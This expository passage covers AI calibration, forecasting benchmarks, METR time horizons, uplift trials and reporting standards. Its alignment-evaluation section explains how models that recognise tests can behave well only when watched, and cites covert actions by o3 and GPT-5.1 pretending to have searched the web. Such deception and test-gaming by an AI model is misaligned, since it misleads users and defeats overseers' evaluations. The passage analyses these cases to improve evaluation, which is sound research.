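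Training can also reduce calibration error by teaching a model its overall success rate, which doesn't help it tell which answers are right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for accurate confidence. Its ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the reward, and its Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of its steps counted as successes, so an agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have had a Brier score of 0.054 and an ECE near zero. The paper attributes much of the improvement to learning this base rate. The agent's AUC early in a task also rose by 0.05 to 0.10, which is better evidence of self-knowledge.

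A model's confidence scores can also fail to rank its answers correctly in only part of their range. In *RubricRefine* (2026), the model Gemma 4 scored 580 candidate solutions to tasks that require software tools. Of the 329 with the top score, 87% were right. None of the solutions scored around 0.8 were right, but 60% of those around 0.6 were. A developer could accept the top-scored solutions and check the rest, but lowering the cut-off to 0.7 would mean accepting the solutions around 0.8 while still excluding the better ones around 0.6.

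### Hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam reports each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on its stated confidence. This error is similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its calibration error. The last column below gives the resulting upper limit on average confidence, which is accuracy plus calibration error. The named models' results come from an encyclopedia article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, that reproduces the leaderboard as of May 2026. The August 2025 results come from an earlier version, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

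| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model, August 2025 | 25% | 50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97% |
| Second most accurate model, autumn 2026 | 47% | 20 | 67% |
| Most accurate model, autumn 2026 | 55% | 39 | 94% |

When the test first appeared, models typically had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80. Calibration error can fall just because a model gets more answers right, so the fall since then doesn't prove that models have become better at recognising their mistakes. For example, a model that always stated 94% confidence would have an error of 84 at 10% accuracy and 39 at 55% accuracy. The model with an error of 20 is more impressive, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy but an error of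 51.

The test also makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. The organisers considered a question only if several leading models had failed it or, on multiple-choice questions, done no better than chance. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but on a test of only the 100 questions it missed, it would show 90% confidence and score zero. This selection affects newer models less because they weren't used to choose the questions. The leaderboard doesn't report AUC, so users can't tell from it whether a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

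### Agents rating their own work

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and asked the agent to rate its confidence after it finished.

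Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. AUC generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. For research tasks like those in GAIA, a newer model's stated confidence may be closer to its actual accuracy on average without being any more useful for deciding which results to check.

The τ-bench result comes from only 26 tasks. If an agent failed 6 of them and had an AUC of 0.75, the 95% interval from one run would be roughly 0.55 to 0.95, and repeating the same tasks would narrow it only somewhat. The original benchmark had 50 of these tasks, but 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. Removing those tasks improved calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

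Rabanser and colleagues summarise an agent's predictability as 1 minus its Brier score. This measure depends on accuracy, although they intend their measures to be independent of it. An agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks and always states 60% confidence scores 0.76, while one that succeeds on 95% and always states 95% confidence scores 0.95. Neither agent's stated confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. The share of variance in outcomes explained by stated confidence would be a fairer measure, since it is 0 for both agents.

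### Forecasts of real events

When a model forecasts an event, its probability is the chance it gives that the event will happen, so 5% is as confident a forecast as 95%. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model tested, and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

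ForecastBench now uses the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. Before adjustment, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces an April 2026 leaderboard on which the superforecasters score 70.9 and the best AI system, from Cassi AI, scores 67.9. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

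Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that compares bots with current human forecasts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

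The ForecastBench result has drawn two objections. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, points out in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The Metaculus result largely answers this objection. The second objection matters more for deciding whether to use these systems. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that repeating this price would score 70.9 on those questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

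Someone who can look up a market price should compare an AI forecast with that price rather than with a 50% guess. A high score on a test that supplies market prices to the AI is weak evidence that it will forecast accurately on questions no market covers.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026 without showing them market prices. The models could search only for information published before that date. On the 54 questions that had a market price, six of the models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. *AI forecasting in 2026* expresses distrust of such retrospective tests because later information often leaks in. In this test, though, models limited to an archive of pages saved before the date still got about four fifths of the improvement from searching, so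 leaks probably can't explain most of it.

Over all 287 questions, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had a Brier Index of 58.4, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.173. That score isn't comparable to GPT-4.5's 0.101 because the two models answered different questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) separates a Brier score into calibration, the ability to tell cases apart, and how balanced the outcomes are. Questions with nearly certain outcomes produce low scores for everyone, and half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five points of 0% or 100%.

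Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, with a Brier score of 0.181, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.110, compared with 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 287 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, so there is little evidence that GPT-6 Astra is miscalibrated. Correcting the average error in each bin would lower both Brier scores to about 0.17, so the gap between the models may be mostly due to calibration. Recalibrating on other resolved questions could reduce that gap.

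These scores evaluate predictions of what will happen, but many decisions depend on what would happen if someone acted. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI at least as good as the best humans on traditional questions but lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, as a remaining challenge.

### Answering some questions and referring the rest

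Selective prediction means using the model's answer when its confidence is above some level and referring the other questions to a person. Raising the level usually lowers the error among the answers used, but more questions go to people. Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $50 and a referral costs $5, and the person is always right. Referral is worthwhile when

probability of a wrong answer × 50 > 5,

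so the company should use an answer only if its probability of being right is at least 90%. With the graded model, 1,000 questions would cost:

| Use answers with confidence of at least | Share answered | Error among these | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 2% | $3,000 |
| 80% | 80% | 8.75% | $4,500 |
| 35% | 100% | 20% | $10,000 |
| Refer everything | 0% | – | $5,000 |

A company that aimed to answer as many questions as possible with an error below 10% would choose the second row and lose $1,500. The 8.75% error is an average, and the 300 answers added at that level have an error of 20%, so using each one costs an expected $10, twice the cost of a referral. If a wrong answer cost only $20, using those answers would cost less than referring the questions, and the second row would be the cheapest at $2,400.

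With the constant model, the company would refer everything and pay $5,000, as it would without any confidence figures. The overconfident model's figures are all above 90%, so if the company took them at face value, it would use every answer and pay $10,000. If it tested the model on questions with known answers and, as a result, set the confidence level for using an answer at 98%, it would pay $3,000, the same as with the graded model.

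People make mistakes too, particularly on the hard questions that a model refers to them. If they got 4% of these questions wrong, each referral would cost an average of $7, and the company should use the model's answers that have at least an 86% probability of being right.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods offer a guarantee that holds for any model, however bad its probabilities are. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) combines them with agreement between samples. A simple version works as follows:

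1. Collect 99 questions whose acceptable answers are known. Ask the model each one many times and rank its different answers by how often they appear.
2. Record the rank of the first acceptable answer to each question, and sort these 99 ranks from lowest to highest.
3. Take the 90th. If it is 2, give users the two most common answers to every new question.

If the new question comes from the same population as the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case one of the two answers is acceptable.

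The 90% is an average over questions and over possible samples of 99. Coverage can be 98% for the easy four fifths of questions and 58% for the rest, so someone with a hard question has a much weaker guarantee than 90%. If hard questions rose from a fifth of the total to half, coverage would drop to 78%. The guarantee would no longer apply because the population had changed.

The guarantee doesn't apply to a selected group of answers either. Some conformal methods produce lists of varying length, and users may assume that a list with only one answer is especially safe. If a tenth of all lists lack an acceptable answer and a fifth contain only one answer, up to half of those single answers could be wrong. A list can also meet the guarantee but be too long to help anyone decide.

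### Predicting success with a separate model

Developers can also train a separate predictor, sometimes called an assessor, to estimate whether a model will succeed on a task. An assessor can work before the model starts, so a company could send a task straight to a person or to a stronger model. Many assessors use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))),

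where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, the probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher and 12% when it is two units lower.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model of several abilities to the results of 65 AI models on 109,564 questions. From a new AI model's results on 16 questions, it predicted that model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The main analysis left out reasoning models, but a preliminary analysis suggested that the results also apply to them.

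This is good evidence that the method can predict averages, but not that it can identify which answers to trust, because a method could get the average exactly right by giving every question the same probability. The method also learns each question's difficulty from other models' answers, which don't exist for a question a user has just written.

A framework called ADeLe avoids that problem. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model reads each question and rates it on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, without seeing how any model answered. An assessor can then use these ratings to predict success on new questions. A company that wants to use these predictions to decide which tasks to refer should test them on its own tasks and check the AUC within each type of task, because pooling easy and hard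 types can inflate it.

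## Reading capability and alignment evaluations as predictions

Companies usually have to choose an AI model before they have seen it do much of their own work, so they rely on evaluations that developers and outside testers run around the time of the model's release. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as write software or answer biology questions. An alignment evaluation tests how it behaves, for example whether it deceives users or gets around restrictions. Either kind of score is useful for a decision only if it predicts what the model will do in use. Companies therefore have reason to ask which event a score predicts, for which users, and with how much error.

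### METR's time horizon

The best-known capability score is the time horizon published by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. It measures tasks by how long they take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation has three steps:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task. The task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
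2. The AI model attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Logistic regression fits the curve

log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t).

This is the item-response formula that many assessors use, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty, so h is the task length with a 50% chance of success, called the 50% time horizon. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and solving for t gives

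80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β).

In METR's original results, from March 2025, the 80% horizon was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 10-hour horizon has these predicted chances:

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 50 hours | 20% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 6.5 minutes | 98% |
| 3 minutes | 99% |

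Suppose a correct result is worth $100 and an undetected mistake costs $400. By the threshold formula, delegating a task is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 400/500, or 80%, so the company should delegate only tasks of up to 2 hours. If a mistake costs $4,900, the threshold rises to 98% and the time limit falls to under 7 minutes.

The curve predicts only success on self-contained software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in 2 hours, since someone who already knows a project would be faster. A 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 10 hours, because models usually finish tasks much sooner than people do.

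Even on METR's own tasks, the horizon is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Forecasting 50% for each of these tasks gives a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasting each task's true success rate would give about 0.08, assuming the mixed third average 50%. To predict the result on a given task, a user therefore mostly needs to know which of these three groups it belongs to, and the horizon doesn't provide that information.

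### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR's data can't confirm the last row of the table, which comes from the assumed shape of the curve. In a note for METR nine months after the original paper, one of the method's main authors explained that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. METR had about 230 tasks in total, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours. A model that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a smaller set can't distinguish 99% reliability from something worse.

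Faulty tasks also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If 2% of the tasks are broken or unfair, even a perfect model scores 98%, and its 99% horizon is zero. According to the same note, the 80% horizon isn't measured separately. It comes from a fitted curve with a single slope, so getting better at very hard tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon.

In a modelling note of March 2026, METR tested how much the results depend on choices like this. It had just corrected a mistake, a penalty term that made the curves too shallow, and the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note then tried other reasonable analyses. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time:

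| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 hours | about 95 minutes |
| Private tasks only | about 7 hours | about 50 minutes |
| Rough correction for errors in human times | about 7.5 hours | about 75 minutes |

In the second row, giving the model more successes surprisingly shortens its 50% horizon. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the standard fit can account for those failures only by making the curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where METR had few tasks and none longer than 30 hours.

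Using the same slope for all models gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fit, which is a good reason to prefer the 8-hour estimate to the 12-hour one. All of these estimates fall within METR's confidence interval for the model. The interval usually extends about a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are selected. A 20% longer horizon is therefore not a good reason for a buyer to choose one current model over another.

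### A tight trend line

METR's chart shows time horizons rising along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line fits closely partly because the horizons span such a large range. Suppose horizons double every six months for six years, and each model is typically off the line by a factor of two. Measured in doublings, the trend has a variance of 12 and the errors have a variance of 1, so R² is 12/13, or 0.92. Yet if the line predicts 10 hours for the next model, the 95% range runs from about 2.5 to 40 hours. Even if the prediction is exactly right, the model's chance of completing a particular 10-hour task is still unknown.

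This line predicts which tasks a model could complete if it tried. It doesn't predict whether the model would follow instructions or avoid harm while doing them, so a high R² is not evidence of safety either.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

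Equal steps on the chart may not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 26 AI models and 228 tasks, replacing the straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve predicted held-out results better than the line did. It was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI on average. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

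Past data also can't determine how the trend will continue. Let E be the horizon under exponential growth, and suppose that growth will in fact level off at a ceiling K. A common curve for this is

horizon = E / (1 + E/K).

When the exponential forecast E is a tenth of the ceiling K, the two curves differ by 9%. When E equals K, they differ by a factor of two, which is about the usual margin of error for one model. Horizons could therefore reach half of their ceiling before any single result clearly departed from exponential growth, though several results together would reveal the departure sooner. METR prefers an exponential because it has seen no slowdown, and says that small differences in early data would imply very different ceilings. These are reasons not to fit a ceiling, but they don't show that none exists.

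The uncertainty is as large in the other direction. The METR note on limitations discusses a forecasting model in which growth becomes faster than exponential. Changing one parameter, for which there is little data, can move the model's predicted date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### The state of the evidence in November 2026

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. It estimates 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with three- or fourfold under the older long-run trend, in which they doubled every six or seven months.

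Results were weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on such tasks too. A year earlier, their evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar", while those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above" it.

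OpenAI's internal data show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports how OpenAI's agents did on its own researchers' work. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models. On the curve used above, a model with a 10-hour horizon would complete about 74% of 3-hour tasks. The 46% and 74% figures come from different tasks, and possibly from different models, so the gap between them is only a rough indication of how far METR's figures overstate success on such work.

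Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons at 80% success estimated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those implied by Google's. These ratios are a less reliable measure of the gap, because Naam had to convert scores on another capability index into time horizons and because impossible tasks can distort a comparison at 80%. If a fifth of real tasks are impossible as assigned, perhaps because a file is missing, no model can reach 80% on tasks of any length, an objection Naam discusses. The 46% figure is enough to show that a company shouldn't use METR's curve to forecast success on its own tasks without a local test.

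Time horizons can differ even more for other kinds of work. The METR note on limitations reports that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly.

### From test scores to effects on people

Psychologists distinguish a test's reliability, which is the consistency of its scores, from its validity, which is the evidence for a particular interpretation of those scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. A mathematics benchmark may be good evidence that a model can solve exam questions but poor evidence that it can reason in general, so one has to validate each claim separately. For a user, the most important kind of validity is predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts the real-world outcome.

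Few benchmarks come with that evidence. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. Krumdick and colleagues show that scores on some benchmarks can predict average scores on others, but those outcomes are test scores too. A model ranking can be identical across benchmarks and still not predict whether people who use the top model get more done.

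A high score on a biology test may not mean that an AI model will make novices much more capable in the laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 44% of questions about practical laboratory problems correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices, who had either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of those without it.

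This result is very imprecise because so few people finished. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI help runs from 9 percentage points fewer completions to 6 points more. The researchers pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the test score greatly overstated the immediate benefit to novices, but it doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. It tested models from mid-2025 and didn't measure what trained biologists could do with them.

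METR has run similar trials with software developers. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. The models' benchmark scores had not predicted the slowdown either.

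A follow-up with newer tools, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI saved time instead. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers from the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). But by then many developers were unwilling to do some tasks without AI and didn't submit them. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the trial likely underestimates the benefit, and METR decided to change the design.

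METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one alternative. Everyone worked on the same task, making a model-training script run faster, with a randomly assigned AI model. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in 8, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the problem of missing tasks, but it measures the advantage of one AI model over another on a single kind of work. If such work takes up a quarter of a researcher's week and the rest takes as long as before, a speed-up of 1.8 times increases total output by only about 12%.

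The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that a model's performance in tests before release doesn't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. The two kinds of trial suggest that this gap can change quickly as models and users change, so a fixed discount on benchmark scores won't correct for it.

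### What zero bad acts can show

Alignment evaluations put a model in staged situations and count how often it does something harmful, such as sabotaging its task. Good results often consist of no bad acts at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

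upper bound ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean trials, the rate of bad acts could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. If using the model saves $50 per task and a bad act costs $1 million, the rate has to be below about 0.005%, and showing this would take 60,000 clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand runs may consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the developer has only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound is 14%. The bound applies only to situations like those tested, so clean results on coding tasks don't bound the rate of misbehaviour in financial trading.

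A model that recognises tests weakens the inference further. Suppose it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does in a share r of the trials, and misbehaves at a rate q otherwise. The rate in the test is then (1 − r) × q, so after n clean trials the bound on q is

3 / (n × (1 − r)).

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 1,000 clean trials show only that q is below about 3%. If it recognises all of them, the trials put no upper limit on q. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised tests are otherwise like real use, but they may be the mildest ones.

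Nobody can measure r precisely, but it isn't negligible. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test can also affect a model's behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained o3 not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They found causal evidence that o3 acts covertly less often when it is aware of being tested, so they couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the improvement.

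### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

Building tests from real use makes them harder to recognise. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write new replies. Before GPT-5.1's release, they found that the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. After release, this behaviour accounted for most of the deceptive replies they identified.

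Like external validation of a medical model, this check compares a forecast with what happened in use. It works best for common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. If a behaviour never appears in the sample, the 3/n bound on its rate still applies. People may also use a new model for things they never asked of the old one.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each trial by counting near misses: they estimate the probability that a query will produce a harmful reply, even if the model usually refuses. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so they can extrapolate from a small test to a much larger set. Their forecasts stayed accurate for up to a thousandfold increase in queries. But the larger set contained the same kind of query, so the results don't show whether the forecasts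 would hold in new situations or for models that recognise tests.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have begun to combine such evidence into an overall argument about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour in all contexts. As evidence, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that the models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

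Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

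The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report, and because Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Some examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

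A second review covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research, and its reviewers had much more access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A safety argument that rests on limited capabilities has to be renewed often. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they more than triple in half a year. A developer that relies on this argument should repeat the capability tests before each major release, and it will need much stronger evidence about behaviour once its models can do serious harm.

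## Reporting performance to the people who decide

The people who decide whether to use a predictive system, such as a hospital board or the managers of an AI company, rarely test it themselves. They rely on the testers' reports, which can be accurate in every figure but leave out information they need to decide.

### Four items for every test

The most developed guidance comes from Van Calster and colleagues, who judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure had to be proper, and it had to describe either purely statistical performance or the quality of decisions, with the costs of errors properly included. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* lists 17 measures that meet both criteria, 14 that meet one, and one, F1, that meets neither. It recommends reporting four items for any medical model:

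- **AUC.** A low value tells developers that they need better predictors.
- **A calibration plot.** Wrong probabilities lead to too much or too little treatment. The same model can overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones, which a single number can hide.
- **Net benefit, with a decision curve.** This is the only item that compares acting on the model with the default policies.
- **The distribution of predictions, shown separately for cases with and without the event.** Readers can see how many cases of each kind fall on either side of any threshold.

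An example from Riley and colleagues shows why the last item is useful. A model estimated the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack for 38,642 people, 7% of whom died. Half of those who died had a predicted risk below 13%, and a quarter had one below 5%. A 5% threshold would therefore flag about three quarters of the people who died, but it would also flag more than a quarter of the survivors, and neither figure can be worked out from the AUC.

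Van Calster and colleagues treat sensitivity, specificity and PPV as optional additions. But a report to a committee with an agreed threshold should have to include the counts of false positives and false negatives, because models with almost equal net benefits can make very different errors, as the two versions of ADNEX did.

### What TRIPOD+AI adds

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for studies that build or test medical prediction models. It covers much that the four items leave out: the intended users and patients, the treatments patients received, the number of events, and enough detail about the model for outsiders to test it. Under the checklist, researchers should report confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and give a reason for each measure they use.

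The checklist covers what to report, not how to evaluate a model. A study can comply without a decision curve, because the checklist mentions clinical utility only as an example of something to measure. Researchers who develop a model should explain how they chose any threshold, but "we maximised the Youden index" would fully satisfy that item. The item doesn't apply to studies that only test an existing model, which are the ones a hospital is most likely to consult.

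### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many used in medicine and hiring, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Under Article 15, the provider must declare the accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. The newsletter article *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from EU AI Regulation Decoded, points out that the Act gives no number for "appropriate", although Article 9 requires testing against metrics defined beforehand.

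The newsletter gives an F1 of 0.91 as its example of a declaration. In a test with 100 events, one system with that score might miss no events and raise about 20 false alarms, while another might miss 16 or 17 events and raise no false alarms. If a missed event is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the second system does more than seven times as much harm. A provider can therefore declare a system's accuracy without telling buyers how much harm the system's errors will do.

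The details are supposed to come from technical standards, which are late. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before the rules for high-risk systems had begun to apply, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) shows that by then the responsible European committee had published a standard for quality management and had 35 more in development. Work on a separate accuracy standard began only on 4 August, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes that standard's scope as requirements and guidance for every sector, so the standard is unlikely to cover how bad a missed tumour is compared with a needless operation.

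### American guidance

The main American guidance for medical devices is a draft that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes 67 pages of advice covering a device's whole life. *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says developers should test performance in representative populations and monitor it after release.

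The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its planned guidance, which ranks below its A-list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version would only make recommendations, so companies wouldn't be legally required to report error costs, default policies or uncertainty. Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. The FDA issued a discussion paper on such devices in August 2026, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

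The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on AI evaluation more generally, and its advice is also voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026. In August it published a separate draft on a new evaluation framework, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests. Such a method is a better starting point for a decision than a general benchmark.

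In a NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. If a model answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly every time, its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%, but its accuracy on similar questions could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. A buyer who plans to ask new questions needs the estimate for similar questions.

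### Reports on AI models

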